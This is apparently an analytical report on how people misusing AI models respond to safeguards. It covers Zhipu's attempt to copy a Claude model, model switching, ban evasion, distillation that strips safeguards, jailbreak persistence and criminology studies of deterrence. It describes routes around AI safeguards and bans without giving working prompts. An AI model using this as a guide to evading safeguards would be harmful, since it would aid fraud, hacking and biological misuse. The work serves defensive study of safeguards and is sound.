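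Anthropic combined several of these measures in February 2026, after its first report on the companies copying Claude. Neowin's *Anthropic accuses China of 'industrial-scale' attempt to steal Claude's abilities* lists stricter verification for educational and research accounts, tools for detecting coordinated accounts, and sharing technical evidence with other AI labs and cloud providers. These measures were not enough to keep well-funded companies out, since the campaigns Anthropic reported for the following months included the largest it had measured. The measures may still have reduced the copying, because the campaigns might have been larger without them, and part of the measured increase may come from better detection.

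A provider could measure the effect more directly by requiring an identity check from a randomly chosen half of the accounts it finds mildly suspicious, then comparing how much misuse it later finds in the two groups. The provider would still miss some returning users, but the comparison would be much more informative than a list of cases. Leaving half unchecked would be hard to justify for accounts that seem dangerous.

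Restricting access in advance may be more effective than making it harder for banned users to return. Anthropic observed no attempts to copy its Mythos models, which are not available to the general public. Few people could have tried, however, so this does not show what would happen if the models were publicly available. From its biology cases, Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, whose identity and institution are known to the provider. Under such a programme, a banned user who opened a new account would have no access to the sensitive capabilities until someone approved it. Anthropic also wants conversations kept for long enough to investigate misuse, which would close the route that the virologists used after the ban.

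## When do they give up or switch to another model?

Malicious users seem to leave a model when getting past its safeguards looks like more trouble than settling for another model. The two clearest cases, both from Anthropic's September 2026 report, are Zhipu's attempt to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills and a scientist's research on bird flu.

### Zhipu's attempt on Claude Fable

In the summer of 2026, Zhipu (called Z.ai outside China) was preparing its GLM-5.3 model and wanted it to be good at hacking. Its researchers used public collections of software flaws to build capture-the-flag challenges. A strong model's solutions to such challenges can help train a weaker model.

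After giving up on Fable, its preferred teacher model, Zhipu switched to the top model of another American lab, whose safeguards it judged weaker. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Anthropic doesn't report how many hours or requests Zhipu spent on Fable, so the case is good evidence of why a capable organisation gave up, but little evidence of how long it tried.

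The loss does not seem to have badly weakened GLM-5.3, which appeared in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, which is higher than Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored. Of the models Zhipu tested, only those two did better on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks. But nobody outside Zhipu knows how good GLM-5.3 would have been with Fable as its teacher, or how much of its skill came from copying. Fable's CyberGym score may also be misleadingly low if its safeguards blocked some of the tasks.

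### The bird flu researcher

The researcher worked in a region where Anthropic does not offer service, connected through rented American servers, and signed up with a privacy-focused e-mail provider. The work was about how bird flu adapts to mammals and causes severe disease beyond the lungs.

The researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 until Anthropic retired it, then switched to Haiku 4.5. Claude helped plan studies, analyse data, prioritise experiments and edit the text. Anthropic judged this help mostly clerical because neither model can do expert-level biology, and estimated that a more capable Claude model would have helped substantially more. It concluded that its safeguards had forced the researcher to use weaker models.

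That is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't describe the researcher being blocked on a stronger model and then switching. The researcher may have tried the stronger models and been refused, or may have kept using a model that was good enough. Even clerical help may have been very useful, because the research group probably had samples of the virus and already knew how to work with them, so time saved on planning and paperwork could have gone into experiments.

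Unlike the virologists' platform, the researcher apparently did not send the blocked work to another company's model, though Anthropic might not know if they had.

### What a safeguard gains from a switch

Uplift is how much more harm a person can do with an AI system than without it. If a safeguard makes someone switch models, it reduces the harm they can do by the uplift from the original model minus the uplift from the replacement.

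As an invented example, suppose a fraudster can cheat 10 people a month without AI and 30 with the model they want. If they can't use that model, the number of people they can cheat depends heavily on what they use instead.

| What the fraudster ends up using | Victims per month | Uplift | Gain from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model they wanted | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| A near-equal substitute | 29 | 19 | 1 |
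| A much weaker substitute | 12 | 2 | 18 |
| No AI | 10 | 0 | 20 |

The safeguard removes only 5% of the uplift if the fraudster switches to the near-equal substitute, but 90% if they switch to the much weaker one, which is nearly as much as if they had stopped using AI. The bird flu case is probably closer to the switch to the weaker substitute, and the Zhipu case to the switch to the near-equal one.

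The safeguard's average benefit across a group of users depends on how many of them find a good substitute. If half of the blocked fraudsters find the near-equal model, 30% use the weak one and 20% stop using AI, the safeguard prevents 9.9 victims per fraudster each month. If 90% find the near-equal model and the rest use the weak one, it prevents only 2.7. In both cases the provider sees all the fraud on its own service stop, so it could easily conclude that the safeguard prevents 20 victims per fraudster each month.

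The table also suggests when people will give up. A fraudster with a near-equal substitute has little reason to spend even an evening on a jailbreak, because success would bring only one more victim a month. If the only alternative is the weak model, success would bring 18 more victims a month, which may justify weeks of work.

How long people try to get past one model's safeguards depends partly on what other models can do. Zhipu might have kept trying for much longer if no other model had been nearly as capable as Fable. The criminals who tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model may have been so persistent because they expected it to do things that no available model could. A company that releases a model far more capable than its competitors' models should probably expect more determined attempts than its records from earlier models suggest.

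### How good the substitutes are

Open-weight models are the most important substitutes, because no provider can ban people from a model that runs on their own computers. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared them with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

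For these short tasks, GLM-5.2 was a cheaper and nearly equal substitute for Opus 4.6. It did slightly worse on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got about as far in the attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which safeguards hardly hindered the testers. The open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again a few times.

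Someone who wanted the best closed models would have lost more capability. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Average scores can hide how much someone loses by switching. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests of Moonshot's open-weight model shortly before its weights became public. Forkast reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for leading American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. But on 41 tasks that required running the attacker's own code on the target, Kimi K3 never succeeded, while the best American models succeeded on about 20. Kimi K3 would have been a fair substitute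 for a hacker who needed help with the early steps of an attack, but almost useless to one who needed help running their own code on the target.

Two later measurements give the gap as a length of time. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers hacking and general ability separately. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index of AI progress to find when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score.

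| Source | Skill | Open-weight models | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, summer 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best models since January | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

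These figures change quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for hacking through most of 2025, so its figures show open models catching up. Epoch AI's larger figure for October comes from different tests, so it doesn't necessarily mean that open models have fallen further behind.

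Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. But public models are the right comparison for displacement, because few malicious users can switch to a model that its developer hasn't released.

How many months open models lag behind matters less to someone whose task an open model can already do. A comment under *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that beyond a certain level, an open model is useful to an experienced programmer even if better ones exist. Open models may have reached that level for some hacking tasks. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. A criminal who wants such an attack doesn't need to get past Fable's safeguards.

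### Moonshot's less capable hacker

Moonshot tried to make its next open model a worse alternative for this kind of work. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and from the practice environments where it learned by trial and error, but kept general programming material. Moonshot did not want its open release to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This safeguard is harder to undo than a trained refusal, because a user would have to teach the model the missing skills instead of just getting it to use skills it already has.

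Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports Moonshot's results on a test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained on the full data solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version, trained on filtered data, solved 81%, and the older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. General programming skill probably accounts for much of the rest, and Moonshot could hardly remove that without ruining the product.

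The filtering also did less to limit what malicious users can get than the 9.5-point drop suggests, because they can switch to DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test. If Moonshot had released the unfiltered version, the best score available from the two models would have been 90.5%, so the filtering lowered it by 4.8 points. It would have lowered it by the full 9.5 if DeepSeek had also filtered its model to 81% or below.

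### Do safeguards only move misuse elsewhere?

Some people doubt that safeguards on a single model achieve much, since a refused user can go elsewhere. The Zhipu case supports this view, as does a breach of Mexican government systems described by Claims Journal (2026). The hacker mainly used Claude, but turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems or needed more information. The security company Gambit said ChatGPT advised the hacker on how to move through the networks and how likely detection was, but OpenAI said its models had refused.

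Switching can also improve the substitutes. Zhipu wanted answers to train its own model, and Anthropic found that copying a strong model can pass on dangerous skills in biology or hacking even if few of the copied exchanges concern those subjects. The original model's safeguards don't carry over. If Fable's safeguards only send companies like Zhipu to a less guarded competitor, everyone else may eventually get a more capable open model.

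The opposing view is that delay, worse tools and a greater chance of detection still reduce harm. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, supports this for beginners. Early successes with jailbreaks gave way to widespread frustration after late 2024, as working methods became harder to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week. The study concludes that safeguards hinder beginners who want to use AI for cybercrime on a large scale. But many forum users also thought that DeepSeek's models had lighter safeguards than American ones, so the beginners knew of an alternative. The study doesn't show how many of them switched to it or what they managed to do there, which weakens it as evidence against displacement.

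Delay helps if defenders use the time. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a chance to prepare, because defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar capabilities without safeguards. Six months may be long enough for a software company to find and fix many flaws. The delay helps less against fraud, because a convincing fake bank letter will probably work just as well six months later.

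Switching can make detection more or less likely, depending on where people go. If every hosted service had an independent 10% chance of catching a certain criminal, someone who used three of them would have about a 27% chance of getting caught. Someone who moves to an open-weight model on their own computer no longer faces any of these checks. A safeguard can even be counterproductive if it pushes a user off a service that would have detected them and warned their victims.

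But running a model privately usually means using a worse one. Kimi K3 has nearly three trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, far too many for a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best available AI within a year. A criminal with one good computer may therefore be up to a year behind. Renting bigger machines narrows the gap, but it costs money and creates a customer record with the company that owns them.

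Both views seem right about different people. Zhipu had the money and skill to find another good model, so safeguards on Fable alone could do little more than inconvenience it. A beginner who relies on jailbreaks copied from a forum may lose weeks or end up with a much worse tool. There is too little evidence to say whether people planning serious harm with biology are more like Zhipu or the beginner.

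The argument also changes if companies act together. Suppose there are only two good models, and they are equally capable. A safeguard on one achieves almost nothing, because malicious users can switch to the other, but safeguards on both achieve a lot. Anyone who judged the first safeguard alone would call it useless, even though the second wouldn't work without it. So evidence of displacement may be a reason to get competitors to adopt a safeguard, and not necessarily a reason to drop it.

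### Why quitting is hard to observe

Forbidden requests stop appearing when someone gives up, moves to another model, finishes the job, or learns to hide better. In the example above, the safeguard prevents 20 victims a month if the fraudster gives up AI altogether, one to 18 if they switch models, and possibly none if they finish the job or hide better.

In October 2025, OpenAI described accounts that used ChatGPT to write Chinese, English and Japanese phishing e-mails, which trick people into revealing passwords or opening malware. Their operators also researched how to automate the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI banned the accounts. A provider can hardly hope for more warning of a switch, but OpenAI still couldn't confirm whether the operators went ahead, or which model they used if they did.

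Using several models doesn't prove that a user was pushed off one of them, either. The studio behind the fake dating apps used Claude for conversations, a small model from another company for suggested replies, and a third model for pictures. It chose a model for each task, and Claude had hardly refused it anything. A Chinese military researcher who used Claude to develop targeting software also ran a model on an internal network and connected the software to it. Anthropic doesn't say whether that model was there for secrecy, convenience or protection against a ban, but the researcher had a substitute ready before losing access to Claude.

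Even an absence of known misuse is hard to interpret. None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers activity up to August, involved Fable or Mythos. These models' stronger safeguards may well have kept hackers away. But Fable 5 came out only in June, so hackers had less than three months to try it, and some may have used it without Anthropic noticing.

Zhipu and the bird flu researcher are the clearest cases partly because neither left Anthropic. Zhipu's employees were still using Opus 4.6, which gave Anthropic a chance to learn why they had dropped Fable. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. If both had moved entirely to an open-weight model after their first refusal, Anthropic would probably have had nothing to report. We can therefore learn more from the known cases about users who switch between one company's models than about those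 who leave the company for good, and almost nothing about those who give up altogether.

AI companies could learn more by checking whether users who disappeared after repeated refusals had opened accounts with a competitor. They could do this without sharing customer lists by comparing scrambled e-mail addresses or payment details. The check would miss careful users who changed both, and anyone who had moved to a model on their own computer.

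## What do studies of fraud and cybercrime show?

Criminologists and security researchers have measured how offenders respond to a warning, a ban or a police raid. AI companies have published little research of this kind. In several studies, many people stopped at the first obstacle, and those who continued were more likely to continue after the next one. None of the studies measured misuse of an AI system, and how well their results apply to AI misuse depends on the obstacle and how hard it was to try again.

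### Searching again after a warning

In February 2021, Pornhub began showing a warning to British users whose search terms suggested they wanted child sexual abuse material. In March 2022 it added a simple chatbot that pointed them to an anonymous helpline. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) analysed 2.18 million sessions that triggered at least one warning between May 2022 and April 2023. A session was all activity on the site from one browser while it kept the same tracking cookie, so it could last for minutes or months.

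About 82% of these sessions triggered only one warning. The researchers' counts also make it possible to work out how often the others continued.

| Warnings so far | Sessions that got this far | Share that triggered another warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,178,513 | 18% |
| 2 | 394,420 | 29% |
| 3 | 115,014 | 40% |
| 4 | 46,379 | 43% |
| 5 | 20,132 | 52% |
| 6 | 10,407 | 54% |
| 7 | 5,626 | 61% |
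| 10 | 1,447 | 72% |

In all, 3,431 sessions reached an eighth warning, compared with the roughly 14 expected if every session had kept the same 18% chance of continuing.

The share of people who continue can rise with each warning even if no one becomes more determined, because the less determined people tend to quit first. Suppose 90 of 100 people have a 10% chance of continuing after each warning, and the other ten have a 70% chance. After the first warning, about 16 people continue, nine from the larger group and seven from the smaller one. The smaller group now makes up almost half of those left, so 36% of them continue after the second warning. After the third, 61% of the remainder continue.

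Part of the rise occurred because heavy users ran more searches, which gave them more chances to trigger a warning. Sessions with one warning contained 25 searches on average, and those with ten warnings contained 115. But the heavy users also triggered warnings at a higher rate, about one in every 12 searches, compared with one in 25 in sessions with a single warning.

The 82% probably overstates how many people gave up. Someone who opened a private window or switched devices started a new session, and someone who went to a different site disappeared from the data. Users whose first action on Pornhub was a forbidden search seem likely to have come for that material, yet only 8% of their sessions triggered a second warning, compared with 24% of the others. Their sessions lasted about a day on average, compared with nearly four weeks for the rest. Scanlan and colleagues suggest that these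 users may have browsed privately more often, which would hide later searches. Some of the search terms were also ambiguous, so some people counted as stopping may never have wanted anything illegal.

The warning's own effect is harder to judge because the researchers had no data from before it began. Forbidden searches did become rarer over the two years. They made up 0.080% of searches in July 2022, when the chatbot was running, and 0.088% in July 2023, when Pornhub had switched it off for most of the month. This is weak evidence that the chatbot reduced these searches, because the site also changed the warning's wording between those months. The helpline could link only 68 calls and chats to the project.

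Of all these studies, this one examines the situation most like a refusal by an AI model, because a person who types a forbidden request is turned down immediately and can easily try again. But Pornhub checked videos before publishing them and tried to keep the forbidden material off the site, so rewording the search was unlikely to help, whereas rewording a request to a chatbot sometimes works. The warning also told people that they were looking for something illegal, which most refusals don't. For both reasons, the 18% probably understates how often people with harmful aims would retry with an AI model.

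### Warnings to hackers

A honeypot is a computer that researchers set up to be attacked so they can watch the attacker. Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, ran two experiments with honeypots at an American university. The computers rejected every password until an intruder had made a set number of attempts, then let the intruder in. Some of the computers, chosen at random, displayed a banner saying that unauthorised use could lead to prosecution and that the system recorded all activity.

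The researchers observed 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers in one experiment and 3,768 on 502 computers in the other. The warning banner shortened intruders' visits but didn't make them leave immediately or return less often. START, the research consortium that helped fund the work, reports in *Study finds that warning banners deter hackers* that the banner increased the chance of intruders leaving sooner by more than 20%.

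A later trial by the same group used a shorter banner, which only told intruders that they were under surveillance. The trial covered 2,942 intrusions on 660 computers. Computers with the banner averaged 4.48 intrusions and those without it averaged 4.44, so the banner didn't keep people away. START's *A Surveillance Banner on Compromised Computer Systems Reduces Hackers’ Active Engagement* (2015) focuses instead on whether intruders typed commands, since an intruder who types none can do little damage. Among computers where the first intruder had typed none, 38% of those with the banner received commands during the second intrusion, compared with 47% of those without it. Where the first intruder had typed commands, the figures were 67% with the banner and 63% without.

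The researchers randomised the computers, but they formed these subgroups after the banner had appeared. If the banner changed who typed commands the first time, the groups were no longer comparable. The results therefore do not establish that a warning restrains hesitant people and has no effect on committed ones.

CrimeSolutions, a US government service that rates crime prevention programmes, reviewed three of the group's trials and rated the banners ineffective. The third trial found no effect on whether intruders looked through files or changed who could use them. The rating seems fair if the banners are meant to make intruders stop, although shorter visits may still limit the damage.

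The trials counted intrusions rather than people, so they can't show whether a few intruders came back many times. Some intruders may not have read the banner. Maimon and colleagues note that hackers use software to scan the internet for open computers and guess passwords, and a warning of prosecution wouldn't deter a program that logs in by itself. Maimon also cautioned that the results may not apply to government and financial networks, which attract more sophisticated hackers.

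For AI providers, these results apply more to warnings that accompany an answer than to refusals, because the intruders already had what they wanted when they saw the banner. The honeypot trials give little reason to expect a user to stop if an AI model answers a dangerous question and adds that the company is monitoring the conversation.

### Warnings to romance fraudsters

A romance fraudster pretends to fall in love with someone online and then asks for money. In *The Restrictive Deterrent Effect of Warning Messages Sent to Active Romance Fraudsters*, Wang, Howell and colleagues (2020) took 546 e-mail addresses from a website where victims report romance fraudsters and randomly assigned each address one of three messages. One accused the recipient of fraud and mentioned a friend facing five years in prison for the same offence. Another just said "Hey", and the third offered to pay for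 a flight. The messages reached 405 addresses, and the researchers waited a month for replies.

Only 9% of the fraudsters who received the warning replied, compared with 17% of those who received the greeting and 22% of those who received the offer of money. A difference this large between the reply rates for the warning and for the other two messages combined would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

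But the warning both raised the threat of prison and revealed that the sender knew about the fraud and so was unlikely to fall for it. Even a fraudster with no fear of the police had good reason to ignore it. A fourth message that accused the fraudster without mentioning prison would have helped to separate the two effects.

Even the offer of money went unanswered 78% of the time. Many of the addresses may have been abandoned, since the website had listed them the year before. The experiment measured whether fraudsters pursued one potential victim, so it provides no evidence that any of them gave up fraud.

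In 2012, Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, offered an economic explanation for why fraudsters drop some people so readily. Sending e-mails costs almost nothing, but dealing with a reply takes hours of work. Fraudsters do worst when someone replies, asks questions for two weeks and never pays. Herley argued that this is why so many fraudulent e-mails tell an absurd story about a fortune in Nigeria. A more believable story would get more replies, but an absurd one puts off the people who would reply and never pay.

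In a hypothetical example, a believable e-mail gets 1,000 replies, each reply costs the fraudster $30 in labour, and ten of the people who reply pay $2,000 each. The fraudster earns $20,000, spends $30,000 and loses $10,000. An absurd e-mail gets only 100 replies, but eight of those people pay, so the fraudster earns $16,000, spends $3,000 and makes a $13,000 profit.

Herley's argument is a model, not a measurement of real fraudsters. If it is right, a fraudster can stay in business for years while giving up on almost every target within minutes. The same person might abandon a chatbot just as quickly if they can do the work another way.

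If a chatbot could handle each reply for $1, the believable e-mail would become the better choice, bringing in $19,000 against $15,900 for the absurd one. The fraudster would then have less reason to drop doubtful victims. Fraud data from before AI may therefore understate how long fraudsters will pursue each target now.

### Coming back to Wikipedia after a ban

Wikipedia is a useful comparison for account bans because anyone can easily open a new account there for free. Its moderators keep records of accounts that they believe belong to the same person. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, used these records to find cases in which someone had an account banned, opened another and had that one banned too. They kept only the first such case for each person, which left 8,551 pairs of accounts.

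The median time between the ban and the new account was four days and 20 hours, but the gaps varied widely, with a standard deviation of 255 days. The new accounts made a median of six edits and lasted three and a half days before they were banned, compared with 15 edits and 18 days for the original accounts. However, 32% of the new accounts outlasted the old ones.

Banned malicious users who returned to Wikipedia had usually been active for longer and made more edits before the ban. Those who apparently didn't return had typically been active for only four hours and made three edits. The researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict who would return. Given one user who returned and one who apparently didn't, it ranked the returning user higher about 78% of the time, based mostly on their editing history. An AI company could try a similar model that uses the age of an account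 and the number of requests it made before the ban.

That model may partly predict who gets caught returning, since a long editing history gives moderators more to compare with a new account. The other results have the same problem. A person who waited a year and wrote about something else would probably escape notice, so the typical return may be slower and more successful than these figures suggest. Niverthi and colleagues can't tell what share of banned users come back. They also cite figures from the discussion site Reddit showing that its moderators identify only 10% of ban evaders.

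The new accounts that outlasted their predecessors tended to have less similar usernames and to swear less. They also edited more of the pages their predecessors had edited than the unsuccessful new accounts did. Because these users kept the same aims while changing their appearance, the finding supports identifying returning AI users by their habits and aims, as Anthropic tries to do, rather than by their e-mail addresses.

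Persistent vandals on Wikipedia are probably easier to recognise than persistent fraudsters on an AI system, because a vandal obsessed with one article has to return to it in public. A fraudster who wants an AI system to write a fake bank letter can ask in many ways, and the request may look much like those of thousands of honest customers.

### Police raids on attack services

Booters are websites that let customers knock other people's websites or internet connections offline with a distributed denial-of-service attack, often for about $20 a month. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied two rounds of police action against booters. The researchers recorded visits to the seized web addresses and compared four datasets on attacks worldwide.

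In December 2022, police seized the addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five of them came back under new addresses, after a median of 19 hours. In May 2023, police seized the addresses of 11 booters, including nine that had come back after the first seizure. All 11 came back, after a median of 42 hours.

Police hit only nine twice, but the difference is unlikely to be due to luck. If each had still had the 52% chance of returning seen after the first raid, the chance of all nine returning would have been about 1 in 350. The first raid seems to have driven out the less committed operators. Two of them announced that they were quitting and tried to sell their websites or programming skills, and most of the others left without an announcement.

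Most customers didn't follow the booters to their new addresses, which received 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. Even so, the number of attacks worldwide returned to normal within about six weeks of the December raid, after falling by 20–40%. That fall may have been partly seasonal, because attacks often decline around Christmas. The May raid had no clear effect.

In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) examined five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. They, too, found that attacks fell only temporarily after the FBI seized 15 booter websites in December 2018.

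Individual booters lost most of their visitors while the market as a whole recovered. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters may have taken over the customers, or that customers found other ways to attack. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, also survived both raids.

The customers showed little skill at adapting. About three-quarters of the internet addresses in the data visited only one of the seized sites. Only 2% of visits came through public proxies, which hide a visitor's address, and none came through Tor, an anonymity network. The customers didn't need to be persistent or careful as long as someone else kept setting up new services.

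Reseller relays, which sell access to AI models, similarly spare their customers effort. Judging by the booter figures, if an AI company shut down a relay, the disruption would probably last weeks rather than months. But relays depend on accounts with the AI company, which can keep closing them with little effort. Booters control their own attack equipment, and each police raid on them took months of preparation and the help of several countries.

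### How much do the most persistent offenders do?

The best-known figures on the concentration of crime come from Marvin Wolfgang and colleagues' study of the childhood police records of 9,945 boys born in Philadelphia in 1945. Tracy, Wolfgang and Figlio (1990), in *Prevalence of Delinquency*, report that 16.2% of the boys had one recorded offence before age 18, 12.4% had two to four, and 6.3% had five or more. According to the encyclopedia article *Criminal Careers*, the small group of repeat offenders committed over half of all the offences.

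These boys also became more likely to reoffend as their offences accumulated. About 54% of those with one offence committed another. A third of those with two offences reached five, which implies an average chance of about 70% of committing each further offence. The pattern was similar among 13,160 boys born in 1958, of whom 7.5% became chronic offenders.

Police records include only the boys' arrests and other contacts with the police. Officers may have watched boys they already knew more closely, which would make offending look more concentrated than it was. AI companies face the same problem if they monitor an account more closely after its first violation.

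Warnings in the Pornhub data are less concentrated than the boys' offences. About 18% of the boys with any police record committed over half of the offences, while the 18% of sessions with two or more warnings produced only 36% of the warnings. About 1% of sessions had at least five warnings, and these produced about 5% of the total. But the Pornhub data cover one year instead of a whole childhood and split one person's searches across several sessions, so the true concentration must be higher, though nobody can calculate by how much from these data.

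Figures for other kinds of cybercrime mostly describe services rather than people. Among the seized booters, the five most popular addresses received 41% of the visits. Some booters sold their capacity to other services or to customers who automated their attacks, and ten of these booters handled 97% of the automated requests. A few large suppliers dominated the market, but these figures give little information about how many attacks a typical customer ordered.

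In *Ravenous Wolves Revisited*, Martinez, Lee and colleagues explain that such figures appeal to the police because, if a few offenders commit most crimes, stopping them prevents the most crime with the fewest resources. An AI company could apply the same logic to fraud, where a few busy groups may cause much of the harm, but it works less well for rare catastrophes. Someone who needs only one successful answer about a pathogen may never appear among the busiest users. In its study of 832 banned accounts, Anthropic also found only a weak link between the breadth of an account's activity and its risk.

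### How often does prevention move crime elsewhere?

Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder, such as better locks or lighting. They recorded whether crime moved elsewhere (displacement) and whether it also fell outside the measure's target (diffusion of benefits). Their results appear in *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing.

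| What offenders might change | Number of checks | Signs of displacement | Signs of wider benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The 26% is the share of checks that found any sign of displacement, not the share of prevented crimes that happened somewhere else. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, displacement to other places was smaller on average than the reduction in crime, so the measures were still worthwhile. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon.

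The figures are only a rough guide to displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that reviewers looked for evidence "consistent with" displacement, which is weaker than proof that offenders had moved. Nearly half of the checks were for movement to another place, usually nearby. Most of the checks would have missed a burglar who turned to internet fraud, and the Center acknowledges that the true amount of displacement may be higher.

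Offenders who are blocked often don't move to another place or type of crime, because moving takes effort and they prefer places and methods they know. If the local supermarket hires a guard, a casual shoplifter won't travel to a distant one. When banks in Sweden introduced new identity checks, cheque fraud fell sharply, and there was no sign that the fraudsters had taken up other crimes. Career criminals and people who commit crimes for money or to pay for an addiction are more likely to move.

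These reasons mostly don't apply when a malicious user switches AI models. The user can open another chatbot in seconds, it works in almost the same way, and it may accept the same prompt. The 26% is therefore probably too low for AI misuse, except where the alternatives are much worse than the model the user wanted. Booters seem a better guide than burglary because their customers could also find a substitute online. Booter attacks recovered within weeks.

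### Why AI misuse may not follow the pattern

The chance of continuing rose with each obstacle in three very different settings: from 18% to 72% on Pornhub, from 54% to about 70% among the Philadelphia boys, and from about half of booters after a first police raid to all of those raided twice. An AI model's refusals probably filter out less determined users in the same way, so a company should expect users who are still trying after ten refusals to be much harder to discourage than the average user. The percentages are unlikely to carry over, partly because the settings differ in what an attempt requires, who or what makes it, and what the person risks.

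Trying again takes only a few seconds on an AI model, as it did on Pornhub. Most Pornhub sessions still stopped after one warning, so ease alone doesn't make everyone persistent. But trying again is much more attractive when it might work. A user who has once got an answer by rewording a request has learned that refusals aren't final, which Pornhub users had little chance to learn.

Automation is a bigger problem for these comparisons, because software keeps going when a person might get bored or frightened and stop. About three months after the December raid, one customer's software began sending around 500 requests a day to a booter that police had already seized, and it continued for about six weeks. The customer may not have noticed that the attacks weren't happening. Anyone counting attempts would have thought this customer was extraordinarily persistent. We can't predict from the studies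 of individual people how many AI users will automate their attempts.

Misusing an AI model also carries little legal risk in most cases. Someone who asks a chatbot for malware and gets a refusal will rarely hear from the police. The Pornhub warning, by contrast, concerned a crime that people go to prison for, and Wang and colleagues' warning mentioned prison. If fear of prosecution explains part of the drop in those studies, ordinary refusals will discourage fewer people than the warnings did.

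Telling people about the law may still help when they don't know it. Many booter customers wrongly believed that the attacks were legal. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning them that the attacks were illegal. Earlier research described by Vu and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stopped growing during those months, while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

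An AI company could easily test this by adding a sentence about the law to a random half of its refusals of requests for things like malware, then comparing how many people in each group tried again. It would have to track people across accounts as far as it could. Otherwise, like the Pornhub study, it would count people who returned in a new session as having stopped.

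## How does the spread of effort among attackers change the risk?

The number of malicious users who get past a safeguard depends on how hard it is to break and how unevenly effort is spread among them. For a given total effort, fewer people succeed if a few of them make most of it. But a stronger safeguard is least likely to stop those few. The mathematics is simple, and most of the difficulty is in its assumptions about sharing, bans, learning and skill.

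### Ten thousand people and one safeguard

Engineers can describe a machine's reliability by the time until it fails. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) argued for measuring security by attackers' effort instead, because a system that nobody attacks can go unbroken forever. Effort in their sense includes money, skill and experience. Hours alone are easier to work with, and many tests of AI safeguards report them.

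The simplest model assumes a constant hazard rate λ, so the next hour of work is as likely to succeed as the first, however many hours have already failed. The safeguard then holds for one hour with probability exp(−λ) and for T hours with probability exp(−λT). A person who works for T hours therefore succeeds with probability

1 − exp(−λT).

If people differ in how long they work, the expected share who succeed is

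1 − E[exp(−λT)],

where E stands for the average over everyone's T.

The AI Security Institute's figure of seven hours comes from a single measurement. If we treat it as the median time to failure, then exp(−7λ) = 1/2, so λ = (ln 2)/7, or about 0.099 per hour.

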